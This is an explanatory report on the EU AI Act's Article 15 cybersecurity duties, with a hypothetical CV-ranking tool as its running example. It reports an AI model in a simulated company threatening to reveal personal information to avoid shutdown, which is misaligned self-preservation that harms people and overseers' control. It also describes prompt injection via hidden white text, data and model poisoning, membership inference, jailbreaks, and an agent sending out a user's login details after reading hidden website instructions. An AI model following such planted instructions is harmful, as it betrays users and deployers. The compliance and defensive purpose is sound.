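# Cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems in the EU, and how adversarial and regression testing can meet them

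## High-risk AI systems and the two kinds of testing

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on those stages, explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The Act bans some practices, sets transparency requirements for certain other systems, and leaves systems with little or no risk largely unregulated. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which other companies build into their own products.

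The Act ranks high-risk AI systems just below banned practices and sets its strictest product requirements for them. Among these is the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15, under which a system must withstand outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. A company that sells such a system needs evidence that it meets this requirement, and adversarial and regression testing can supply a good part of that evidence. In adversarial testing, the tester acts as an attacker and tries to make the system fail. In regression testing, the tester repeats earlier tests after a change to check whether anything that worked before now fails.

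### A law on the pattern of product safety

The Act treats an AI system much as older EU laws treat a toy or a lift. RTR, the Austrian regulator for broadcasting and telecommunications, notes that legislators modelled the Act in many respects on existing product law. The Act sets general requirements for areas such as risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity. Before the system goes on the market, a conformity assessment must show that it meets these requirements. The company then applies the CE marking to declare that the system conforms. From then on, national market surveillance authorities can check the system and take measures against it.

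Under Article 43, companies carry out the conformity assessment for most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, without an outside body, through a procedure called "internal control". For biometric systems, such as face recognition, a company may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards (European standards written at the Commission's request and referenced in the Official Journal) or, where they exist, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it must bring in a notified body, an officially approved outside assessor. AI in a regulated product generally follows the procedure in that product's own law.

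For most stand-alone systems, a market surveillance authority may therefore be the first outsider to read the test results, by which time the system is already in use.

### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. One concerns products covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I. If such a product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment, an AI system is high-risk when it is the product itself or a safety component of it.

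*AI Act Update*, a client note from the law firm Skadden (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), describes an AI system that monitors wear on a lift's cable and shuts the lift down when the wear becomes unsafe. That system is a safety component because its purpose is safety. A system that controls how fast the lift's doors close is also a safety component because a malfunction could injure somebody, even though its purpose is not mainly safety. A system that only works out the best order of floors to stop at is not a safety component.

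Annex I has two sections. Products in Section A, such as medical devices, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, including Article 15. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, equivalent requirements are to be introduced through each sector's own legislation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act to move machinery from Section A to Section B. It also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where Section A laws already give equal protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not also apply.

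The other route is Annex III, which lists uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A use in one of these areas counts only if it is specifically listed. In employment, for example, the list includes filtering job applications but not allocating office space to staff.

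An AI system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. This is the use its maker describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) warn that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service will not help a company whose marketing promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but regulators are likely to rely on them.

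Article 6 also exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a human assessment. For recruitment, the European Commission bases eligibility on whether a system evaluates candidates. A program that converts CVs into a common file format may qualify, while one that gives each CV a suitability score may not. Systems that profile people never qualify.

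### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The company licenses a large language model from a supplier and trains it further on several years of CVs and the hiring decisions that followed. An employer uploads a job description and the CVs it has received. The tool scores each CV and lists the applicants from best to worst, and a busy recruiter may read only the first few.

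This tool is high-risk. The Commission's draft guidelines describe almost the same product, one that compares CVs with job descriptions or historical hiring data and produces scores and a "top 5" list. The recruiter can overrule the list, but the tool is still high-risk because the ranking remains a primary input to the decision. Splitting the tool into separate modules for reading, scoring and sorting CVs would not change this, since the guidelines treat such a combination as a single system. Scoring people on how well they are likely to do a job is probably also profiling, which would rule out the exemption in any case.

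Under Article 3, the software company is the provider because it develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The employer is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority in the course of its work. Most testing duties fall on the provider. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if they place systems on the EU market or if people in the EU use the output, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law.

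Under Article 25, an employer becomes a provider, even unintentionally, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. It also becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk one, for example by setting up a general office assistant to rank job applicants.

The model supplier is responsible for its model under the chapter on general-purpose AI, while the provider is responsible for the finished tool. Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree on the information and assistance that the provider needs to comply, with an exception for open-source tools. A small software company may struggle to get much of this from a large model developer.

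The tool is exposed in several places:

- Applicants write the input themselves, and each of them has a reason to want a higher score.
- The training data includes past hiring decisions. These may carry old prejudices, and anyone able to add or edit records could also plant false ones.
- The supplier updates the underlying model. When it retires the old version, the provider has to repeat its own training on the new one, and the result is in effect a different system behind the same screen.

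### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules will apply to Annex III systems, including the CV tool, from 2 December 2027, and to AI systems in products under Annex I from 2 August 2028. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively, because the technical standards and national authorities that providers would depend on were not ready. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, three days after its publication in the Official Journal (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

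According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date may keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly, the system must meet all the requirements, including conformity assessment. This exemption could be short-lived for the CV tool. If the supplier replaces the language model in 2028, the provider will have to decide whether the tool's design has changed significantly, and it would be hard to argue that it hasn't.

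### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 groups cybersecurity with two neighbouring qualities, accuracy and robustness. The CV tool offers a case of each.

Accuracy concerns how often the system gets things right in ordinary use. If experienced recruiters decide which of 1,000 applications deserve an interview, and the tool agrees with them on 900, its accuracy by that measure is 90%. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum figure. The provider must state the level and the metric in the instructions for use.

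Robustness is resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies that nobody caused on purpose. For example, suppose an applicant sends a scanned CV in two columns. The text-extraction software runs the columns together and records ten years of experience as one year, so a strong candidate drops to the bottom of the list. A robust tool would handle the layout correctly, or at least flag the file for a person to read.

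Under Article 15, cybersecurity means resilience to attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. For example, a job applicant might add a line of white text to the white background of a CV, telling the model that this candidate is outstanding and belongs at the top. The recruiter would not notice the line, but the model would receive it with the rest of the text and might act on it.

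The scanned CV and the white text can produce equally bad rankings, but a provider cannot test for them in the same way. It can estimate how often scanned CVs cause errors by counting the errors in a representative sample of real applications. That sample may contain no hidden text, in which case testing on it would not reveal the attack. Once applicants learn that the trick works, they will use it as often as they like, so its frequency in last year's applications is a poor guide to next year's.

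### Where the two kinds of testing come from

Adversarial testing comes from computer security. Organisations have long hired penetration testers, specialists who try to break into a network with the owner's permission and report how they did it. For the CV tool, a tester might take 100 CVs that the tool ranks low, add hidden instructions to each and count how many reach the top five. If 30 do, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal) is 30%. That figure applies only to the attack tested, and a more inventive tester might find wording that works on 60 of the CVs.

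Regression testing comes from software engineering. A repair in one part of a program can break another part, so programmers keep a set of tests and rerun it after every change. A test that passed before and now fails points to a regression. The provider of the CV tool would keep a fixed set of applications, run them through the tool after each update and compare the new rankings with the old.

Both methods grew up around conventional software, and machine learning makes both of them harder.

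The system is hard to test partly because nobody has a full specification of what it should do. A tester can look up the correct output of a payroll program for a given salary and tax code, but no document states the correct position of every possible CV for every possible job. The provider trained a model on examples because nobody could write the rules down. Testers can instead ask recruiters for their judgement, though recruiters disagree with one another. They can also check relations that should hold whatever the right answer is. For example, adding white text that no reader can see should not move a candidate up the list. This second approach suits adversarial testing well because the tester does not need to know the candidate's correct position.

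Even so, the success of an attack on an AI system is harder to judge than that of a network break-in. A penetration tester either gets into the network or doesn't, but if hidden text lifts a candidate from eighth place to sixth, someone has to decide whether that counts as a success, and they should do so before the test.

The other difficulty is that retraining a language model can shift any of its outputs, including those with no visible connection to the reason for the update. In a conventional program, an engineer can often trace which functions depend on a changed line and concentrate on those. But a language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, and training can adjust all of them together.

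Average scores can hide this. Suppose the old version of the CV tool agrees with the recruiters on 900 of the 1,000 applications and the new version on 920. The new version is better on average, but it still gets 80 applications wrong, and the old version may have got all 80 right. An application that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong is called a negative flip. To find negative flips, the provider has to compare the two versions application by application.

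The same holds for security. A new model may ignore the hidden instructions that worked on its predecessor but follow differently worded ones that the old model ignored. A provider that tested its tool against attacks before the first sale therefore has to repeat those attacks whenever the supplier updates the model, and also look for new ones.

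## What Article 15 requires for cybersecurity

Article 15 has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 sets a common standard for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 2 covers measurement, paragraph 3 covers the accuracy figures that customers receive, paragraph 4 covers robustness, and paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Of Articles 9 to 15, it amends only Articles 10 and 11, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows no changes to Article 15. It did add a paragraph to Article 42 about the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets that law's cybersecurity requirements can count as meeting those of Article 15 too. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the amendment repeats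 it in the AI Act to make it easier to find.

Article 15 deals more with how the system itself behaves than the neighbouring articles do. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, which four raters sorted into three groups: 27 address a risk specific to AI, such as biased training data, 40 prescribe a process, and 20 prescribe a document. All 18 requirements in Article 9, on risk management, fell into the process group, while six of the eight in Article 15 address AI-specific risks. The paper also lists 40 risk sources behind the legal text, with a separate entry for each of the five kinds of attack and weakness named in Article 15(5).

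These counts depend on the raters' judgement. The raters agreed least about which requirements address AI-specific risks, and all four worked at the same institution. The list also predates the amendment. Three of the 40 risk sources come from Article 10(5), whose content has since moved to a new Article 4a, but the eight requirements in Article 15 are unaffected.

### Paragraphs 1 to 4

Under Article 15(1), a high-risk system must be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level, and it must stay consistent in all three throughout its lifecycle. Article 8 adds that providers must take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The required level can therefore rise as defences improve, even if the law does not change.

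The Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistently". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that Article 12 uses "lifetime" instead. The two words may be synonyms, or "lifetime" may mean the period of use and "lifecycle" everything from the first design to decommissioning. The broader meaning seems to require even an unfinished prototype to be secure, but Article 2(8) exempts development and testing before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. Nolte and colleagues suggest that "lifecycle" may instead mean that providers should consider the requirements while designing the system. This makes sense for the CV tool, because the provider decides early how to extract text from a file, and that choice determines whether invisible text reaches the model. Both the narrower and broader meanings include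 the period of use, so the duty continues after the sale.

Nolte and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers often measure stability by the variance of a metric over time, and that low variance could count as performing "consistently". Low variance cannot be enough for security, however. Suppose a provider attacks two tools every quarter for a year. The attack success rate is 20% every quarter for the first tool, and 2%, 6%, 2% and 6% for the second. The first tool is perfectly consistent but much less secure. Variance is useful only alongside a limit on the attack success rate, which has to come from the "appropriate level" required in the same sentence as "consistently".

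Attackers can also get better, so the provider needs to look for new attacks even when nobody has updated the model.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not name cybersecurity. The recitals, which explain the Act's articles but are not legally binding, give no reason for the omission. *Recital 74* compares developing these benchmarks and methods with legal metrology, the law that keeps commercial measurements accurate, and calls for the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities.

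One possible reason is that security is harder to measure in this way, since attackers change their behaviour to defeat the test. Another is that the EU already had a separate system of cybersecurity certification under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, and Article 42(2) of the AI Act lets certificates from that system count towards Article 15. The omission probably matters little, because the Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and a ranking tool that applicants can manipulate with hidden text is failing at its purpose. An attack success rate therefore fits reasonably well under "other relevant performance metrics". Nolte and colleagues describe the methods in paragraph 2 as intended for cybersecurity, which goes beyond the Act's wording.

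Paragraph 3, which requires the instructions for use to state accuracy figures, also omits cybersecurity, though Article 13 requires the instructions to cover it. The choice of accuracy metric can also affect measured robustness, because researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between ordinary and altered inputs. Suppose 20 unsuitable applicants, all of whom the CV tool previously rejected, add hidden text and take the first 20 places. The tool's agreement with recruiters falls only from 90% to 88% across 1,000 applications, but it falls to zero among the first 20 names, the ones a busy recruiter reads. Nolte and colleagues call for research into "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks the metric that makes its system look best.

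Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It also covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. If the CV tool kept learning from hiring decisions, its rankings would shape its future training data, because employers rarely hire applicants whose CVs they haven't read. An applicant who got the job by hiding text in a CV would become a training example of a successful candidate, so an attack on the tool's input could also poison its training data.

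### The duty to resist attacks

The main duty, in the first sentence of Article 15(5), is to withstand unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the system. It applies to the whole system, including parts that don't involve AI. Recital 76 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains that attackers can target AI-specific assets, such as training data and trained models, or the system's other digital assets and "the underlying ICT infrastructure". Providers should take that infrastructure into account "as appropriate". The duty therefore also covers an intruder who steals an administrator's password and reorders the CV tool's lists, which alters the tool's outputs without touching the model.

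Nolte and colleagues place "adversarial robustness", the machine-learning term for a model's resistance to deliberately altered inputs, under cybersecurity, although the name suggests that it belongs under paragraph 4, on robustness. They interpret the Act's "robustness" as covering only what researchers call non-adversarial robustness, such as coping with noisy data or a new kind of input.

The drafting history supports treating attacks as a cybersecurity matter. The 2019 ethics guidelines from the Commission's expert group put resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety", and a 2020 Commission White Paper still listed it under robustness and accuracy. The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, separated robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity, and moved attacks to cybersecurity. Recital 27 still uses "technical robustness" to cover resilience against attempts to alter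 a system, which Nolte and colleagues regard as a leftover from the earlier texts. Article 15 is clearer than the drafting history because paragraph 5, which covers cybersecurity, names adversarial examples.

Nolte and colleagues see a remaining conflict with the Cybersecurity Act, whose definition of cybersecurity covers accidents as well as attacks. They worry that this creates ambiguity when a certificate under that law counts towards Article 15. The practical risk looks small, because a certificate that also covers accidents does the provider no harm. A certificate that did not cover attacks on AI models would be a more serious problem, but under Article 42(2) a certificate already counts only towards the requirements it covers.

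### What is appropriate to the circumstances and the risks

The second sentence of Article 15(5) requires the technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The law does not require an unbreakable system. Nolte and colleagues argue that it could not, because nobody can anticipate every attack and attackers adapt to the defences they meet. Article 9(5) likewise allows some risk to remain, provided it "is judged to be acceptable".

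"Relevant circumstances" could mean only the important ones. Nolte and colleagues also consider a broader reading, based on Article 13, which requires the instructions for use to describe "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect cybersecurity. This reading would exclude only unknown and unforeseeable circumstances. Both readings cover a well-publicised trick such as white text, which is important and foreseeable once job seekers are sharing advice about it online. The choice matters more for attacks known only from laboratory research, which a provider might call foreseeable but unimportant.

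The "risks" are those to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a provider should set its priorities accordingly. In a hiring system, if attackers manipulate the ranking, other applicants may lose a fair chance at a job, and if they extract CVs from the model, people lose their privacy. If a competitor copies the model, the main loss is the provider's revenue, which the Act does not aim to protect. Theft still matters under Article 15 when the thief can use the copy to develop better attacks on the original.

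The wording may also set a lower standard for cybersecurity than for robustness. Paragraph 4, on robustness, says "as resilient as possible", while paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, says only "resilient". Nolte and colleagues conclude that the standard for cybersecurity is slightly lower, perhaps because a provider has less control over attackers than over its own errors. But the text is open to doubt, because "as possible" can also soften a duty, and "shall be resilient" sounds absolute until the next sentence qualifies it. Article 9(5) narrows the difference further by requiring providers to eliminate or reduce the risks they have identified, whatever the cause, as far as is technically feasible through design and development. Providers would be unwise to treat the missing words as a reason to do less.

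Article 15(4) calls for "technical and organisational measures", but Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions. Recital 76 uses the wider phrase "suitable measures, such as security controls", and other EU security laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation, require both technical and organisational measures. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether Article 15(5) implicitly requires organisational measures, such as staff training and rules on who may change the training data. Even if it does not, a provider will struggle without them, because the third sentence of Article 15(5) calls for responding to attacks and resolving them, and software cannot do all of that unattended.

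### Five targets and five actions

The third sentence covers vulnerabilities specific to AI. It requires measures, "where appropriate", to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

**Data poisoning** is tampering with the training data. The CV tool learns from past hiring decisions, so someone with access to those records could add 200 invented candidates who all hold the same obscure certificate and were hired. The tool may then learn to favour the certificate, which would benefit whoever sells it.

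**Model poisoning**, as the Act uses the term, is tampering with a pre-trained component that the provider uses in training. For example, if an attacker alters a supplier's language model so that a certain phrase triggers a high score, the provider's own training may not remove the trigger. Nolte and colleagues describe model poisoning more broadly, as manipulation of a trained model. An attack on the provider's finished model falls outside the Act's narrower description, but it still breaches the system, so the first sentence of Article 15(5) applies.

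**Adversarial examples** are inputs designed to make the model make a mistake. This attack is also called model evasion. An applicant might replace a few letters with near-identical ones from another alphabet, or try different synonyms until the score jumps, and a recruiter would notice nothing odd.

**Confidentiality attacks** use the model's outputs to recover secret information. A person with an account could submit many slightly different CVs and study the scores to copy the model, or to find out whether a particular person's CV was in the training data. Recital 76 mentions the second technique, called membership inference. These attacks do not clearly fit the first sentence of Article 15(5), which covers attempts to "alter" the system, because an attacker who only reads information may alter nothing. One answer is that the attacker has altered the system's use by turning a ranking tool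 into a means of looking people up. Recital 76 is also broader than the article and includes attempts to compromise a system's "security properties".

**Model flaws** is the vaguest item on the list. Nolte and colleagues note that the term has no established meaning in machine learning. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a programming error, but the other attacks on the list can succeed against a model that has no such errors. Nolte and colleagues propose that the term covers flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. Under this reading, a CV tool that scores badly scanned files too low has a robustness problem. If the tool gives any CV over 40 pages the maximum score, and applicants can find this out, it has a model flaw that matters for cybersecurity.

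Combining the five targets with the five actions gives 25 possible kinds of measure. The Act does not define the actions or prescribe particular measures. In the examples below, "respond" means reacting immediately, "resolve" means removing the cause, and "control" means limiting the damage from attacks that succeed.

| Target | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
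| Data poisoning | Restrict who can add or edit hiring records | Search for unusual groups of similar records | Pause training and set the records aside | Delete the false records and retrain | Limit how much any one source contributes to the training data |
| Model poisoning | Accept models only from a verified source | Test each new model for hidden triggers | Return to the previous model | Replace the altered component | Limit the data and functions the model can reach |
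| Adversarial examples | Remove text that no reader can see | Compare the extracted text with the visible page | Send suspicious CVs to a recruiter | Correct the weakness and repeat the attack | Have recruiters read a sample of CVs from the whole list |
| Confidentiality attacks | Remove names and addresses before training | Look for long runs of near-identical CVs | Suspend the account | Retrain without the exposed records | Cap the number of queries and show ranks instead of exact scores |
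| Model flaws | Check a model's known weaknesses before choosing it | Probe the tool with unusual files | Warn employers and switch off the affected function | Correct or retrain the model | Keep a manual review for unusual files |

"Where appropriate" means a provider need not fill every cell. For example, if the CV tool never learns from employers' data after release, the provider has little reason to monitor that data for poisoning. The provider should still be able to explain each gap, and cost alone would be a weak reason for leaving a serious risk unaddressed. The grid also makes it easier to notice a one-sided defence, such as a tool with several input filters but no plan for what to do if an applicant gets past them.

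### Hidden instructions

An instruction in white text for the CV tool to rank a candidate first is an example of prompt injection. The attacker puts instructions into material that a language model reads, and the model follows them as though they came from its operator. This works because the model receives both its operator's instructions and the applicant's CV as text, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish them.

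Article 15 does not mention prompt injection, but the first sentence of paragraph 5 describes it well, because an outsider alters the system's output by exploiting a vulnerability. The third sentence probably covers it too, as an input "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Although the model followed an instruction, the result is plainly wrong when measured against the tool's purpose, which is to rank people by their suitability for a job. Even if a provider successfully argued that the model made no mistake, the general duty would still apply, because Nolte and colleagues regard the list in the third sentence as non-exhaustive. They also place jailbreaks, in which a user prompts a language model to ignore its safety limits, closer to cybersecurity than to robustness.

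The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so the courts have not had a chance to decide whether Article 15 covers prompt injection. A provider that leaves it out of its security work would have only a weak argument for doing so.

Nolte and colleagues propose treating a vulnerability as specific to AI if it would disappear when a non-AI model, such as a set of rules written by hand, replaced the AI model. Under this test, whether a weakness to hidden text is specific to AI depends on what the text says. The hidden sentence "rank this candidate first" would not affect a simple program that counts keywords, so that weakness is specific to AI. But a hidden list of programming languages would also mislead the keyword counter, so that weakness is not. The general duty covers both cases, and removing invisible text helps against both.

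### Applicants and other authorised users

The duty in Article 15(5) concerns "unauthorised third parties", but an applicant has permission to submit a CV. If this permission made the applicant authorised for every purpose, the duty would not cover white text in the CV.

Under that reading, the paragraph would offer little protection against adversarial examples. The people who attack a model through its inputs are often allowed to provide those inputs, such as travellers at an automated border gate or customers applying for a loan. It makes more sense to ask what the permission covers. An employer who invites applicants to describe their experience has not permitted them to give orders to its software. Recital 76 supports this approach by referring to "malicious third parties", which draws attention to the person's intent. Nolte and colleagues even use "malicious" when they quote Article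 15(5), although the binding text uses "unauthorised".

The requirement that the attacker exploit a system vulnerability narrows the scope of Article 15's cybersecurity rules. An applicant who falsely claims ten years of experience in plain black text also alters the ranking, but the lie would work equally well on a human reader. It exploits the employer's trust rather than a vulnerability in the CV tool, so Article 15 does not require the tool to detect it.

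A recruiter who misuses the tool may not count as a "third party". A recruiter might get the tool to ignore its ban on considering age, or manipulate the scores to help a friend. Even if the employer never authorised this, the recruiter works for the deployer and has a valid account. The provider still cannot safely ignore such misuse, because Article 9 separately requires it to assess risks under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". In practice, the provider should include recruiters among its possible attackers and let its lawyers decide whether they are third parties.

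### Systems and the models inside them

Most research on adversarial examples and poisoning is about models, but Article 15 regulates systems. Besides its language model, the CV tool includes a text extractor, a database, a user interface and the code that turns scores into a list.

A provider needs to test the assembled tool as well as its parts, because components that each work as intended can be vulnerable in combination. In the white-text attack, the text extractor correctly copies every word in a file, and the language model follows clear instructions, as its developers intended. The attack succeeds because the two are connected. Nolte and colleagues argue that Article 15 requires an individual assessment of each component, from which the provider then derives the performance of the whole system. They base this on the third sentence of paragraph 5, which refers separately to training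 data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model. That is a lot to infer from a list of attacks, and they themselves mention interdependencies between technical solutions as a difficulty.

*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a 2023 report on Article 15 by the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, also takes the system as its starting point. It says that current methods cannot fully secure some AI models, and relies on protections elsewhere in the system to compensate. The provider of the CV tool, for example, may be unable to stop a supplier's language model from following hidden instructions, but can remove invisible text before it reaches the model. A weakness in a model therefore does not automatically put the system in breach, but the provider has to show that the surrounding protections work.

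### AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions with limited human supervision, often using other software. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but that Article 15 applies only to those that are high-risk. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which is hard to determine when the agent can do many kinds of work. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, such a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses.

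Agents make prompt injection more dangerous because they can act on what they read. Hidden text in a CV can move a candidate up the CV tool's list. If an agent with access to the company's email reads the same file, the text could cause it to send the other applicants' CVs to a stranger. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a comparable case from 2025 with Antigravity, Google's coding agent. Attackers hid instructions in a website, and the agent collected a user's login details and code and sent them out. In the terms of Article 15(5), the attackers altered the system's use as well as its output.

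The damage an agent can do depends largely on its tools and permissions, which the deployer often chooses. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act places light demands on deployers, given how much control they have. The provider of a high-risk agent can partly compensate through design, for instance by making the agent ask a person before it sends a file outside the company.

Some serious failures involve no attacker. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude worked as an agent in a simulated company. Claude learned from emails that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Article 15(5) would not apply to a high-risk agent that did the same, because no third party had exploited a vulnerability. The robustness duty in paragraph 4 is the nearest alternative,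 but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it mainly covers technical faults and feedback loops, and largely leaves out agents that pursue their goals in unintended ways.

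## Where the AI Act asks for test evidence

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient to attack but doesn't name a test that would demonstrate it. The duty to test comes from Article 9, on risk management. Other articles set out what the provider must record, who can read the record, and what the provider must keep checking after the sale.

A test of the CV tool shows how these articles work together. Suppose the provider decides in advance that hidden instructions may lift a low-ranked CV into the top five in no more than 2% of attempts. An engineer hides instructions in white text in 500 low-ranked CVs, and 40 of them reach the top five, an attack success rate of 8%. The provider adds a filter that removes invisible text. The engineer repeats the attack, and six CVs reach the top five, a rate of 1.2%.

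### The duty to test

Article 9(6), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires testing for two purposes. The first is to identify "the most appropriate and targeted risk management measures". The engineer's first run did this by showing that the tool needed a filter. The second is to ensure that the system performs consistently and is "in compliance with the requirements set out in this Section". That section includes Article 15, so the provider has to test the tool's resistance to attacks as well as its accuracy.

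The provider must test whether the tool complies with Article 15(5), but the Act does not use the term "adversarial testing" for high-risk systems. Article 55 uses the term for the most powerful general-purpose models, so a provider could argue that the legislators deliberately left it out of Article 9. This is a fair argument against treating any one method as compulsory. Still, tests with ordinary CVs alone cannot show that the tool complies with Article 15(5). Other evidence can help, such as a review of the code that removes invisible text, but it would be hard to show that the tool resists attacks without testing it against any.

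Article 9(8) requires providers to test "as appropriate" during development, and always before the system goes on sale or into use. They must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. In the example, the metric is the attack success rate and the threshold is 2%. The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold", but the term most naturally means a limit on how often something may go wrong, rather than a requirement that it never does. The Act gives no figures, so the provider has to choose the limit and justify it.

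Because the threshold must be "prior defined", a provider is not allowed to measure 8%, then set the limit at 10% and declare a pass. However, the provider does not have to send its threshold to anyone before the test, so often only its own records show whether the threshold was set first. A version-control system stores the date of every change, so a file kept in one is better evidence than an undated document.

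Article 9(7) also allows testing in real-world conditions, for example by ranking real applicants for real vacancies before the tool goes on sale. Article 60 then requires the provider to submit a test plan to the market surveillance authority for approval, so an authority learns about the testing before the product is released. Attacking the tool with invented CVs in the provider's own offices needs no approval, and most adversarial testing is likely to be of this kind.

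### What the provider must write down

Article 11 requires the provider, before putting the system on the market, to draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which under point 2(g) include the testing procedures, the test data, the metrics, and "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". Because this covers all reports, the report on the first run belongs in the file too, even though the tool failed. That report is also the best evidence that the filter works, because the second result means little without the first to compare it with.

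Point 2(g) names accuracy and robustness but includes cybersecurity only under "other relevant requirements". Point 2(h) lists "cybersecurity measures put in place" without further detail. A provider that read only point 2(h) might describe its filter but leave out the test evidence. Together, the two points call for both a description of the filter and the tests that show how well it works.

Several other points in Annex IV help a reader judge a test report. Point 4 requires the provider to explain why its metrics are appropriate. Point 1(a) requires it to identify the system's version and how that version relates to earlier ones, and point 6 requires it to describe relevant changes over the system's life. Readers need these version details because a report on a version with last year's language model is weak evidence about the version now on sale.

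Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified form. The amended Article 11, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires the Commission to draw up a form for this purpose and notified bodies to accept it. This simplifies the paperwork but does not change the requirements of Article 15. The form will determine how much detail about tests these providers have to include.

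Article 17 requires the provider to have a written quality management system that includes "examination, test and validation procedures" for use before, during and after development, "and the frequency with which they have to be carried out". The Act lets the provider choose the frequency. But once the provider of the CV tool has written that it will repeat the hidden-text attack every quarter, an authority can check whether there are four reports for the year. Article 17 also requires an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff, which should show who is responsible for a missing report.

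A small provider may scale its quality management system to its size, but must keep "the degree of rigour and the level of protection required". AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives practical guidance on testing and validation in its *Quality management system guideline*, and on the contents and storage of the technical documentation in its *Technical documentation guideline*.

Customers receive much less. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "against which the high-risk AI system has been tested and validated". This implies that the provider has tested cybersecurity. The article explicitly requires metrics only for accuracy, so a provider might describe the level of cybersecurity in words. For the CV tool, the provider could usefully state that 1.2% of CVs with hidden instructions reached the top five in the latest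 test, and that the test did not include scanned documents. Disclosing that scanned documents were not tested would help attackers as well as employers. When deciding how much detail to give, the provider therefore has to weigh this risk against its duty to disclose known circumstances that may affect security.

### Who reads the test report before the sale

The CV tool follows the internal-control route, since Article 43(2), reproduced on springlex, prescribes it for points 2 to 8 of Annex III and employment is point 4. Annex VI describes the procedure in three steps, and the provider carries out each of them:

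- It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
- It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements.
- It verifies that the design and development process, and the plans for monitoring the system after release, are consistent with the documentation.

At the company that makes the CV tool, the engineer's reports might go to a compliance manager. The manager checks that the 1.2% result is below the limit and that the engineer tested the version about to go on sale. The company then signs the EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. Annex VI does not require the reviewer to be independent of the development team, so in a company of ten people, the engineer who ran the attack may also review the reports.

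The provider has to keep the documentation for ten years under Article 18 and give it to authorities on request, but no authority receives a copy automatically. Providers of most Annex III systems must also upload their instructions for use to a public EU database, so an applicant or a journalist could read what the provider says about the tool's cybersecurity, but not the test reports behind it.

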